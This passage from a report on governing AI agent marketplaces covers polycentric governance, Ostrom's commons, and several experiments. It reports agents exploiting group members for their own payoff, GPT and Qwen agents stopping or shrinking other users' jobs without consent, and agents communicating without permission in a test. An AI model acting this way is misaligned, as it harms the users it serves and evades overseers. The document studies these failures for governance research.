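Popper expected mistakes in small reforms to do little damage and be easy to correct. But a new payment rule for AI agents might empty thousands of accounts before anyone could repeal it. Short trials are also unlikely to reveal rare disasters. If a rule allows a ruinous theft on one day in 500, there is a 94 per cent chance that none will occur during a 30-day trial.

Defenders of the evolutionary approach can reply that the early trials should be run in simulation. Kumar and colleagues' search took about 180 simulations and cost $50 to $100, and no real agent's owner lost anything. A simulation of 2,000 days would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of those thefts, but only if the simulated agents could discover how to commit one. Kumar and colleagues did not test their rules in another world and used the same language model for every agent.

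Another safeguard is to limit what may vary. In Rehm's fishery, laws could change catch limits and fines but could not create money, because every transfer had to balance. A marketplace could let its complaint period vary between two and thirty days while keeping its cap on daily spending fixed. Designers can also guide variation more loosely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes EvolutionaryAgent, a system whose designers steer how social norms evolve without intervening at every step. Any fixed limit is still a piece of blueprint design, and it has to be right before the trials begin. But to set a spending cap, a designer needs to know only how large a loss the owners can bear, which is much less than they would need to know to specify a whole system of institutions.

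For trials on real users, Campbell proposed introducing a reform in stages and choosing at random who gets it first. Fewer people suffer if it fails, and those still waiting provide a fair comparison. But on an open platform, an owner who dislikes the new rule could keep re-registering the same agent until it landed in the group without it. If cheats did this more often than honest sellers, the rule would appear to reduce fraud when it had only moved the cheats into that group.

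## Polycentric governance: many centres of authority

Polycentric governance is governance by several centres of authority that are formally independent but take account of one another. No designer has to know enough to write rules for everyone, and a bad rule harms mainly the members of the centre that adopted it, provided the centres don't all make the same mistake. This form of governance relies partly on owners moving their agents to another marketplace when they dislike a rule, because an operator who loses customers has a reason to reconsider it. Re-registering an agent to dodge a new rule is less useful, since it spoils the trial of that rule.

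### Many centres, one system

The political scientists Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren and the economist Charles Tiebout introduced the idea of polycentric governance in a 1961 article on American metropolitan areas. Reformers wanted to merge each area's many municipalities and special districts into a single government. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied that different services work best at different scales. A neighbourhood can look after its own playground, but only a regional body can do much about smog. Governments could also buy services they were too small to produce. The city of Lakewood, for example, paid Los Angeles County for policing instead of setting up its own force.

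They argued that governments form a system to the extent that they compete, make agreements, or take their conflicts to a central body such as a court. They did not assume that many governments would work well together. If one town pours sewage into a river, and the next town downstream can neither bargain with it nor sue it, the towns are independent centres of authority but hardly form a system.

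In a polycentric system, no centre can abolish another's authority at will. Decentralisation doesn't require this. A company that lets ten branch managers set their own complaint periods has decentralised the decision, but head office can take it back. AgentCity's three branches don't meet the condition for polycentricity, since they divide the work under one constitution.

A centre of authority makes rules that bind its members and punishes those who break them. A free market has many independent participants too, but a shop doesn't govern its customers. Centres may also have to cooperate where ordinary competitors would not, for example by telling one another which accounts have been used for fraud.

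### Elinor Ostrom's commons

Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and colleague, provided the best-known evidence that people can run such centres themselves. She studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, where whatever one person takes is unavailable to others and excluding people is hard. Many economists thought that only private ownership or state control could prevent their overuse.

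Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) described communities that had managed without either, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids villagers to send more cows to the common summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Farmers around Valencia take irrigation disputes to a water court that meets every week outside the cathedral. According to Zosh et al., she compiled hundreds of successful cases.

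Ostrom derived eight design principles by comparing communities that had lasted with some that had failed. The list could reflect her choice of cases, but Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found that they largely supported it. The table marks which principles depend on lasting identities, small groups or face-to-face monitoring, which an agent ecosystem may lack.

| Principle | Which of the three conditions it assumes |
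|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Lasting identity |
| Rules on use and upkeep that fit local conditions | None |
| Most people affected by a rule can help to change it | Lasting identity, small groups |
| Monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users | Small groups, face-to-face monitoring |
| Penalties that start low and rise with repeated offences | Lasting identity |
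| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Small groups |
| Outside authorities let users make their own rules | None |
| Large systems consist of smaller organisations in layers | None |

Identity is the most serious gap, since penalties never rise for a seller who can keep registering under new names.

Monitoring may be easier to replace. Where farmers take water in turn, the next farmer is already waiting and can see whether the current one stops on time, so monitoring takes almost no extra effort. For agents, a platform's log can serve the same purpose if they can't alter it. Size is less of an obstacle than it seems, because Ostrom's cases ranged from about 50 people to 15,000, and the larger ones were organised in layers.

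The principle about outside authorities depends on whoever owns the platform, though it assumes nothing about the members. Meta replaced Moltbook's rules within days of buying the site, and it could do the same to any rules that the agents' owners agreed among themselves.

Members may not discover the principles on their own either. In a simulation by Zosh et al., learning agents that elected representatives managed a commons fairly well, but penalties that rise with repeated offences did not emerge.

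### The commons game, with people and with agents

Ostrom also took the problem into the laboratory. In a typical version of her game, eight players divide their tokens between a safe investment, which pays 5 cents a token, and a common pool. If the pool holds X tokens, each of them pays

23 − 0.25X cents

The group does best with 36 tokens in the pool. Each token then pays 14 cents, 9 more than the safe investment, so the group gains $3.24. But a player who adds another token keeps everything it pays, while the other seven bear most of the loss from the lower rate. If all eight follow their own interest, they put in 64 tokens, each token pays 7 cents, and the group gains $1.28, about 40 per cent of the maximum.

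*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could talk, groups whose members could punish one another, and groups that talked once and could then punish. According to Ruan and Zhang, efficiency in Ostrom's experiments rose from 37 per cent without communication to between 97 and 100 per cent with repeated communication and self-imposed sanctions.

Ruan and Zhang add that people comply better with rules they made themselves than with identical rules imposed from outside. One study they cite, Abatayo and Lynham (2016), supports this less strongly than they suggest. It found no difference in how much people took from the pool under self-chosen and imposed rules, unless the people who chose their own rules could also talk to each other.

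AI agents seem to need the power to punish more than people do. According to Ruan and Zhang, five agents in a 2025 replication by Dante reached 100 per cent efficiency with agreements and sanctions but failed when they could only communicate. In the original experiment, repeated communication without sanctions had helped people considerably. People may be ashamed to break a promise made face to face, and agents may have no equivalent. Despite this important difference in outcome, Dante's dissertation *Behavior in Silico*, which reconstructs the experiment with AI agents, describes the experiment's central results as reproduced.

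A newcomer who never joined the agreement is harder to restrain. *Restitution Over Deterrence* describes a fishing game in which one greedy outsider reduced the stock to zero within two or three rounds, despite social pressure. When a majority vote could immediately return an offender's catch to the lake, groups did 2.7 to 4.3 times as well, with models from four families.

Taking back the catch works even if the offender plans to vanish and return under another name, whereas a fine on future earnings does not. It requires that the catch is still within reach and that most voters are honest, and an attacker can gain a majority by registering enough agents.

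### How large should a centre be?

These games have one group and one resource. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) ask how a population might divide into groups when the agent in charge of each group, its centre, pursues its own interest.

Running a group costs κ per round, and its m members, including the centre, share this equally. Every member except the centre also loses ℓ per round by giving up control of its own decisions. The centre can exploit a member, which transfers d per round from the member to the centre. Membership is binding for L rounds, after which an exploited member notices and leaves with probability α. After each round, the interaction continues with probability δ.

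An agent that stays on its own pays the whole cost κ. Joining an honest group is worthwhile if the saving covers the loss of control:

κ − κ/m ≥ ℓ, which gives m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ)

This sets a minimum size. The maximum comes from the centre's side. When a member leaves, the centre's own share of the cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), an increase of κ/(m(m − 1)). In a group of three, that is a sixth of the total cost. In a group of thirty, it is 1/870, which the centre will hardly notice. The threat of one member leaving keeps the centre honest only if

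m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / (d(1 − δ^L))

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use a cost of 1, a loss of control of 0.6, a gain from exploitation of 0.4, a continuation probability of 0.99, five binding rounds and certain exit. The minimum group size is then 1/0.4 = 2.5, so a group needs at least three members. The right-hand side of the second condition is 0.951/(0.4 × 0.049), or about 48.5. A group of seven meets the condition, since 7 × 6 = 42, but a group of eight does not, since 8 × 7 = 56.

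The table shows how the two incentives change with size. Exploiting one member for the five rounds brings the centre an expected 1.96.

| Group size | Member's gain per round from joining an honest group | Centre's expected loss if one member leaves for good |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.10 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

A single group of thirty agents would burden its members least if its centre were honest, but it also gives the centre the least incentive to be honest. Dividing the thirty agents into groups of three to seven would create between five and ten centres.

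The range of workable group sizes depends heavily on how easily members can leave. If exploited members leave only a quarter of the time, the largest group that the centre would not exploit has four members. If membership binds them for twenty rounds, it has three. With a loss of control of 0.8 and a gain from exploitation of 1, a group would need at least five members to be worth joining, but the centre would exploit any group larger than four, so no group size would work, however many centres there were.

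An owner whose agent has spent a year building a reputation on one platform will hesitate to leave if the reputation can't move too. Letting agents take their records with them would therefore improve accountability in this model more than adding another platform that owners can't move to without losing their agents' reputations.

The model also implies that individual exit cannot restrain the operator of a marketplace of ordinary size, because one departure from a membership of 10,000 changes nobody's costs. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that audits, legal sanctions, reputation or members leaving together could keep larger groups honest.

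### Many centres, little restraint

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then had AI agents play the game, using the same values. Each run had 30 GPT-6 Luna agents, each told to maximise its own payoff, and lasted 20 epochs of five rounds. In five runs, one agent began in charge of all thirty, while in the other five the agents started independent. Exploited members always left at the end of the epoch, and any agent could offer to become a centre.

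An epoch counted as polycentric if at least two groups had between three and seven members. Of the 200 epochs, 117 met this criterion, and every run had at least eight polycentric epochs.

| | One centre at the start | Independent start |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric epochs | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of agents' time in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Share of members' time under exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
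| Centres' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Several centres arose without a designer, but they did not protect their members much. In four of the five runs that began with one centre, the centres' share was above 100 per cent, which means that the members as a whole would have been better off on their own. In all five runs where members started out independent, they made a small gain, though the centres still took more than nine-tenths of the total.

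Group sizes never settled into the range the theory recommends. Agents joined large groups to save on costs, and some groups grew to as many as fourteen agents. The centres exploited their members, who left to join or found other groups. Because epochs were classified only by group size, an epoch could count as polycentric even if exploitation was widespread.

One reason exit failed is that centres could replace the members they lost. The theory assumes that a departed member leaves a permanent gap, but in the simulation former members could later become able to return, and new ones could join. Some centres explicitly noted this when they decided to exploit. Departures would do even less harm to a popular platform for AI agents with thousands of new arrivals every day.

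In the simulation, every exploited member also knew about the exploitation, which is a generous assumption. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, describes a marketplace that Anthropic ran for a week in December 2025, where AI agents traded belongings for 69 employees. Some employees were represented by a stronger model than others. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker. Yet people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage and rated their deals almost exactly as fair as the others did.

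Nobody was exploiting those employees, but a member whose platform quietly steered the best offers elsewhere would have the same difficulty, because people see only the deal they got. Having several platforms helps because an auditor could place identical orders on all of them and publish the prices.

### Disputes that no centre can settle

Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. Suppose a buyer's agent on marketplace A orders a $40 translation from a seller on marketplace B, then complains that it never arrived. A's rules favour the buyer unless the seller can prove delivery. B's rules favour the seller unless the buyer objects within two days, and this buyer took three. Both marketplaces can apply their own rules correctly and reach opposite results, and neither can take money from the other's member.

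In the terms of the 1961 article, these marketplaces are independent centres that don't yet form a system. They lack a body that both accept. Human institutions have created such bodies without merging. Banks compete for customers, but they join card networks whose rules determine which bank bears the loss when a cardholder disputes a payment. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in most countries enforce awards that private arbitrators make in other countries.

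Both arrangements work because the losing side has assets that someone can seize. Agent marketplaces could reproduce this by each leaving a deposit with a shared arbitrator, which would pay the buyer's $40 out of B's deposit and let B recover it from the seller. Getting every marketplace to join would be harder, because one with most of the trade can dictate terms to a small rival and may have no reason to accept a neutral arbitrator.

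Arbitration also requires a party to bring a complaint against. Baronchelli is at least as concerned with terms that spread across thousands of bargains, such as a going price or a standard clause. Nobody authorises these terms, even though an owner authorises each deal that an agent makes. A buyer who pays too much because sellers' agents have learned not to undercut one another has no breach of contract to take to an arbitrator.

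A competition authority could investigate such a case, since it can examine a whole market without waiting for one party to sue another. Baronchelli considers human markets the better model because different institutions in them hold different powers. His test is whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach someone with the authority to correct it. Several platforms that each police only their own members would fail this test.

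### Centres that run on the same model

Formal independence gives little protection when every centre makes the same mistake. If one model advises eight marketplaces, a rumour of fraud could lead all eight to freeze payments on the same afternoon.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) produced a failure of this kind with 50 GPT agents that each had to choose a road. After one extra sentence warned them that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all get stuck on one road.

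In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. A human-run marketplace might similarly gain the trade that eight identical ones had frozen, which would benefit its owner but not the customers of the other eight.

Giving each agent different information can help a group complete more jobs. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete at most eight jobs between them. Groups running on a model called Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent's instructions contained a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine agents saw the same number. Groups running on Gemini also did best with different numbers. Different numbers did not help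 groups running on Haiku, whose agents made the same choice in every condition.

Using different models is a more direct answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol 1,988 situations in which a centre run by Luna had decided whether to exploit more of its members. Sol chose to do so in 41.8 per cent of them and Luna in 31.8 per cent. The two models agreed in 66 per cent of the situations, compared with about 53 per cent expected by chance at those rates. Even two models in the same series can therefore run their centres quite differently.

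Their written explanations differed too. In situations where Sol exploited and Luna did not, Luna mostly wrote about the higher costs that would follow when members left, while Sol mostly wrote about how soon others would replace them. This variety makes a simultaneous failure less likely, but it also means that a member's treatment depends on which model is in charge. Both models volunteered to lead in more than 96 per cent of the situations where they had the chance, so willingness to lead would not help members choose between them.

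### Competition towards lax rules

Centres that compete for members may relax their rules to attract them. American lawyers have argued for half a century about whether this happens in corporate law. A company can choose which state's corporate law governs it, and many large ones choose Delaware. William Cary argued in 1974 that states were competing to please managers at the expense of shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so managers who need capital have a reason to choose good law.

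The two positions differ on whether the people who choose the rules bear the harm. Suppose a safety check costs the publisher of a skill $20 and prevents an average loss of $50. If the skill's users would bear that loss, and can tell which registry runs the check, they will pay up to $50 more for a checked skill. The publisher can then earn up to $30 more by choosing the strict registry. But if the loss would fall on strangers, as with a skill that sends fraudulent messages, users have no reason to pay extra, and the publisher saves $20 by choosing the lax registry.

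Competition can therefore improve the rules that protect a centre's own members, as long as members can compare centres and move between them, but it tends to weaken the rules that protect everyone else. Making registries pay for the damage their skills do to outsiders would correct this, as would a minimum standard for all registries. Either remedy needs an authority that a lax registry cannot opt out of, which limits how independent the centres can be.

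### One agent each, or one for everyone

Dividing authority also makes coordination harder. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams with a separate agent for each user. The tests covered 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for releasing code, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and friends sharing a food order or a trip. The users' requests competed for the resource but left room for sensible compromises.

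Teams did worse in all four settings, even when their agents could message one another. The table gives some results for Claude Opus 5.

| Setting | Measure | One agent per user | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Release queue | Value of released code, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
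| Clinic, with each patient's details spread over several calls | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 70% | 85% |

In the fourth setting, the single agent honoured a particular user's request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as teams did. Some failures came from nobody taking charge. With the computing budget, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run.

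Communication failed because agents often placed orders before reading their messages. In the shared orders, the user's request had been sent to the agent that placed the final order in at least 94 per cent of the completed team runs, but it had reached that agent's working context before the order was placed in only 47 to 67 per cent.

The results are a serious objection to leaving agents to coordinate by conversation. They are weaker evidence against polycentric governance, because the separate agents had no authority over anyone and few rules to settle their competing claims. When Paliskara and colleagues added some structure, much of the gap closed:

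- With the computing budget, an extra agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value brought teams of four and eight above the single agent, though not teams of sixteen.
- In the release queue, Opus 5 teams reached 97 per cent with a leader, a stated order of priority and a decision to drop the last item. They did about as well without the leader when every agent knew the order.
- In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call raised Opus 5's success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent across all scenarios. The single agent, without those instructions, managed 84.3 per cent.
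- For shared orders, software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46 per cent when the same runs were simply repeated.

A different fix worked in each setting, and three of the four needed no central decision-maker. But someone had to notice why the agents were failing, write the rule and have the power to apply it to every user's agent. The clinic would do this in its own setting, but there might be nobody to do it on infrastructure that several companies share.

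The single agent could also read every user's request, which rival owners might not allow. Two firms bidding for the same contract would not give one agent both their limits. The single agent was also trying to serve everyone, whereas the centres in *The Delegation Dilemma* pursued their own interests, and members fared worst in the runs that began with one centre in charge. To compare the arrangements fairly, researchers could divide sixteen users among four coordinators, give each coordinator some interest of its own, let users switch between them, and have all four share one budget and one procedure for resolving disputes.

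## Which rules to fix early and how to revise the rest

Even coordinators that compete for users need some rules that none of them can change alone, such as who may stop an agent. Designers can fix a few such rules in advance and put most of their effort into a procedure for changing the rest. This requires less prediction than a full blueprint, but designers must still choose the fixed rules well, and the procedure must keep pace with changes in the agents.

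### Three levels of rules

*Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (Ostrom, 2011) distinguishes three levels of decision. At the operational level, people act within the existing rules. At the collective-choice level, they make and change those rules. At the constitutional level, they decide who may help make the rules and by what procedure.

Suppose a marketplace allows two days for complaints, and a buyer's agent receives a poor translation on Monday. Whether to complain by Wednesday is an operational decision. A committee of two buyers, two sellers and one member of the operator's staff can extend the deadline to ten days, which is a collective-choice decision. Creating that committee and letting three votes carry a motion was a constitutional decision.

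One grievance can pass through all three levels. If many buyers miss the deadline, they will ask the committee for a longer one. If the operator's member always sides with the sellers, who pay the fees, the buyers will demand a different committee. *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) calls this move to a more favourable level "level-shifting".

McGinnis also expects people to be more cooperative when they decide broad constitutional questions, because their immediate interests are less obvious. A seller knows roughly what a ten-day deadline would cost, but not which disputes a new committee will face over the next five years. AI agents could weaken this effect, because an owner could use them to simulate a thousand disputes under each proposed committee and then support the committee that was most profitable for the owner.

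### Build now or learn first?

Ruan argues for building institutions before social patterns "calcify". While protocols and habits are still changing, few people have invested in arrangements that new rules would disrupt. Ruan cites ICANN as a precedent, founded when the Internet had about 150 million users. Ruan estimates that the first institutions for agents could run on $1–5 million a year, so money need not be an obstacle.

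Agent ecosystems lack the US government backing that ICANN had. Ruan concludes that design needs to start even sooner for them, but it's at least as plausible that rules without a powerful backer won't hold, however early they appear. Ruan also accepts that Parsons' framework tends to favour stability over changes in values, and considers this an advantage for an ecosystem with hardly any institutions.

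The British scholar David Collingridge described the opposing problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later, "control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, early knowledge is limited because many effects become evident only after people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into economic life.

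Ruan and Collingridge agree that change becomes harder with time, but they draw different lessons. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are quick and cheap to correct and, when the cost of correction is unknown, options with low fixed costs. He preferred many small units to a few large ones, even at some loss of efficiency. He also thought that experience with similar decisions could help people avoid the biggest mistakes. For example, designers can learn from The DAO that someone may have to reverse a payment, even if they don't know how next year's agents will behave.

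### When committing now beats waiting

A hypothetical example illustrates how much depends on the cost of reversing a rule. A marketplace is considering whether to require sellers' agents to keep signed records of every delivery. The rule would save $100,000 a year in disputes if it suits the agents, but would slow trade and lose $100,000 a year if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, and after a year the marketplace will know whether the rule suits the agents, even if it hasn't adopted it.

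Waiting until the second year adds a one-off cost of $40,000, because sellers must then rebuild software they already use. If the marketplace adopts the rule now, dropping it later costs either $10,000 or $80,000, depending on how many other systems rely on the records by then. The table gives the total over two years.

| Choice | Rule suits the agents | Rule doesn't suit them | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
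| Commit now, cheap to reverse | $200,000 | −$110,000 | $45,000 |
| Commit now, expensive to reverse | $200,000 | −$180,000 | $10,000 |
| Wait a year, then adopt only if suitable | $60,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

Committing now is better if dropping the rule costs less than $40,000, and waiting is better if it costs more.

Being able to drop a rule matters more the longer the marketplace runs. Suppose the rule has a 60 per cent chance of suiting the agents and the marketplace runs for ten years. Waiting is then worth $516,000 on average. Committing now is worth $544,000 if the marketplace can drop the rule for $40,000, but only $200,000 if it can never drop it.

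These figures hold only if the marketplace learns something by waiting. If trying the rule is the only way to find out whether it works, waiting a year doesn't change the odds. With even odds over two years, adopting the rule in the second year would bring no expected gain and still cost the extra $40,000, so waiting is worth nothing. Even the rule that costs $80,000 to drop is then worth trying now. A trial on a small share of trades would be better still, if the marketplace can arrange one.

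### Criteria for an early rule

The example suggests three criteria for fixing a rule early. The first is that the lack of a rule could cause irreversible harm. The marketplace lost at most some savings by going a year without the rule, but waiting would do much more harm if a theft in that year could ruin owners who had no way to recover their money.

The second criterion is that the need stays the same across models, which makes the rule more likely to suit next year's agents. The team structure from Tang China would fail this test because it ranked first with one model and last with another.

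The third is that people can recognise when the rule has failed. The marketplace could limit its losses because people knew after a year that the rule was bad. Without that knowledge, it would have gone on losing $100,000 a year.

Fixing a rule early can mean adopting it early or making it hard to change, and the example supports only early adoption. Making a rule hard to change needs a separate justification, such as the risk that someone will want to remove it just when it matters most.

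| Candidate | Irreversible harm without it? | Same need across models? | Recognisable failure? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the responsible operator | Yes | Yes | Yes, by trying to reach operators | Fix the requirement, leave the format open |
| Authority to stop agents | Yes | Yes | Yes, through drills | Fix early and make it hard to remove |
| Incident reporting | Often, because evidence disappears | The duty, but not the list of incidents | Partly, because unreported incidents are hard to see | Fix the duty, revise the definitions |
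| Reputation scoring | Seldom | No | Slowly | Revise often |
| Rules for agent courts | Sometimes | Only for a basic right of appeal | Partly | Fix the right of appeal, revise the rest |

The strongest candidate for a rule to fix early is that every agent must have an identified operator. Törnberg argues that accountability has to rest on identifiable people or organisations because agents can be copied, replaced or reconfigured. If nobody recorded who ran an agent, an investigator may be unable to find out later. To test the rule, a platform could pick a hundred agents at random and count how many operators respond within an hour. Some attackers will use stolen identities. A public list of names would also expose honest operators, so the platform could keep the names sealed until an arbitrator asks for them.

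The rule for stopping agents needs to specify what triggers a stop as well as who may order one, because people with the authority to stop agents may not use it. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping a test in which agents were already communicating without permission. Stopping agents can do damage, for example by leaving a traveller with a cancelled flight and no replacement, and a rival could raise a false alarm. One safeguard would be to end each stop after 24 hours unless a second body confirms it.

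A channel for reporting incidents should exist from the start, because some of the agents in the July intrusion saw no way to report it. The list of reportable incidents should stay open to revision, since one drawn up that spring might well have omitted notes left in a software service. Platforms could plant harmless test incidents to measure how many get reported, and revise the list as they learn.

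Reputation is a harder case. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers a robust reputation system critical, because a good reputation can be worth more to an agent than the gain from one fraud. This is a reason to set up some system early, but not to fix its formula. For example, the best way to score an agent after its owner changes its model may depend on the models. A platform that keeps the underlying records can recalculate every score when it changes the formula.

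Most rules for courts also depend on facts that emerge through trade, such as the price of a job and how often buyers lie. The right to appeal against exclusion is the exception, because a business shut out for months may not survive. A platform could offer human review from the first day and work out its rules of evidence later.

### Törnberg's seven principles

Törnberg combines a few fixed commitments with continual revision. The seven principles in the table, published in November 2026, draw on research into collective action, organisations and the production of knowledge. Törnberg illustrates them with scientific publishing by AI agents.

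| Principle | Application to a journal |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal contribution | Operators earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them to submit papers |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their authority by performing well, and authors can appeal |
| Separate functions | Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound, apart from how much attention it deserves |
| Independent judgement | Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, model families |
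| Criticism and correction | Acceptance is provisional, and replications earn rewards |
| Human direction | People set the research goals, and agents choose how to pursue them |
| Institutional learning | People compare rules by experiment and revise them |

The last principle applies to the other six, because participants will adapt to each of them. For example, operators might earn credits with superficial reviews, so the reviews themselves may need checking. Törnberg also warns that two rules that work well separately may work badly together.

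Törnberg proposes comparing rules by giving matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. Researchers would measure what the agents achieve separately from whether they stay within the purposes that people set, since a rule could improve results but make agents less likely to stay within those purposes. Such experiments can't establish whether the purposes are legitimate. Törnberg leaves that judgment to human authority, which must itself answer to the people affected.

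Törnberg runs MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that has a machine-readable constitution. Each version is numbered, and a public log records what participants do, so an outsider could trace how participants' behavior changed after a rule changed. MoltJournal implements the first five principles. Törnberg offers it as an illustration and reports no results, so there is no evidence yet that the seventh works in practice.

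### Sandbox economies

Another way to reduce the harm from early mistakes is to limit how far they spread. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe "sandbox economies", linked digital markets in which agents trade. These may arise by design or by accident, and their boundary with the human economy may be more or less permeable. A test market with play money, for example, is intentional and almost impermeable. Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead to accidental and highly permeable economies, as when agents start buying and selling on ordinary websites.

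They want guardrails in place beforehand because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for people to supervise. They cite as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. In a permeable agent economy, a similar crash could spread to people's savings.

One proposal is a separate currency for agents. Suppose an exchange converts at most $50,000 of this currency into dollars each hour. A thief who steals the equivalent of $1 million would need at least twenty hours to convert it all, which gives staff time to respond. But honest owners would also have to wait if they lost confidence in the currency and wanted their money out.

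Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed economy would be useless. No single company controls how permeable an open economy becomes, and a marketplace that limits withdrawals may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* makes the boundary easier to adjust by dividing it into six "gates": legal standing, finance, digital services, physical infrastructure, scarce resources such as computing power, and the labour market. Authorities could open or close each gate separately, or make access depend on the agent. For example, an agent that can create other agents might make ordinary payments freely but need a verified person's approval to borrow.

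### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. Ruan's plan would apply one to the ecosystem's founding values. Opponents of a bad rule would then not have to organise a majority to repeal it, because it would lapse unless its supporters organised one to keep it. This can make a rule politically easier to reverse, though it doesn't reduce the work of rebuilding software.

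Renewal can still become a formality. The US Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent. A useful rule can also lapse because its supporters are busy or can't agree on details, so it would be dangerous to put an expiry date on the power to stop agents.

Rules for agents may work better if they expire when the agents change rather than on a calendar date. For example, a rule setting a deadline for complaints could expire once half the sellers' agents have changed models, since the evidence behind the deadline would then be out of date. The expiry clause must also specify what replaces the deadline, or buyers could lose the right to complain.

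### Who changes the rules for change?

A procedure for changing rules is itself a blueprint. The dissertation *Governing Governance* (2017) formalises rules for which institutional changes people may enact and when. Under such rules, a marketplace might let its committee move the complaint deadline by at most three days a month, and only for future trades. The marketplace's designers would still have to choose the committee and these limits before knowing who will join.

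The designer needs less knowledge for this than for a full set of institutions. To appoint the committee, the designer only has to know that a bad deadline hurts both buyers and sellers, not what the best deadline is. But the constitutional rules may also be wrong, and so may any procedure added for changing them. McGinnis prefers to treat design as one part of an institution's development, partly because the word "design" wrongly suggests that analysts can give communities unbiased advice.

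Whoever controls the procedure for changing rules can control all the rules it governs. Giving each verified owner one vote would stop a company with thousands of agents from outvoting everyone else, but the company could still lobby the operator to change who votes.

Collingridge thought that learning by trial and error requires rival groups to share power, each with a veto. In a marketplace of AI agents, giving buyers and sellers a veto each would make capture harder. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how to give weaker groups real influence. People who receive fraudulent messages from the marketplace's agents may never have used the marketplace, so they would probably have no veto.

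Vetoes also slow decisions down, and speed is the most serious problem. The agents in the July intrusion filled a message board within three hours, and many committees cannot meet that quickly.

One reply is that in an emergency, staff can stop the agents first and the committee can decide afterwards which rules to change. Simulation could shorten the second step. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes simulated economies in which people can test policies and market rules, and see how participants adapt over time, before applying them. A committee could compare ten complaint deadlines this way before it votes, although the results would be only as good as the simulated agents.

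Donnat's gates respond faster because they can withdraw access automatically when an agent's abilities or permissions change. This works only if the gate can verify the change, and agents may misrepresent themselves. Donnat's sample conditions also use levels such as "high" autonomy, which nobody has yet turned into measurable thresholds.

Even a fast procedure can miss a danger that arises from several reasonable changes together. Donnat describes a firm whose agent trades shares within strict limits. To keep up with competitors, the firm removes the limits and lets the agent trade derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets. Separately, regulators allow automated systems to enter binding contracts, and clearing houses start accepting orders directly from agents. The agent can now commit the firm to obligations that affect other companies, faster than people can follow.

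The firm reviewed its own limits and the regulators reviewed their own rules, but neither had reason to examine the combination. Donnat suggests that clearing houses impose delays or disclosure on any agent with broad permissions and few limits. A clearing house could act without waiting for the firm or the regulators, but it would need a reliable way to learn that the firm had removed the limits.
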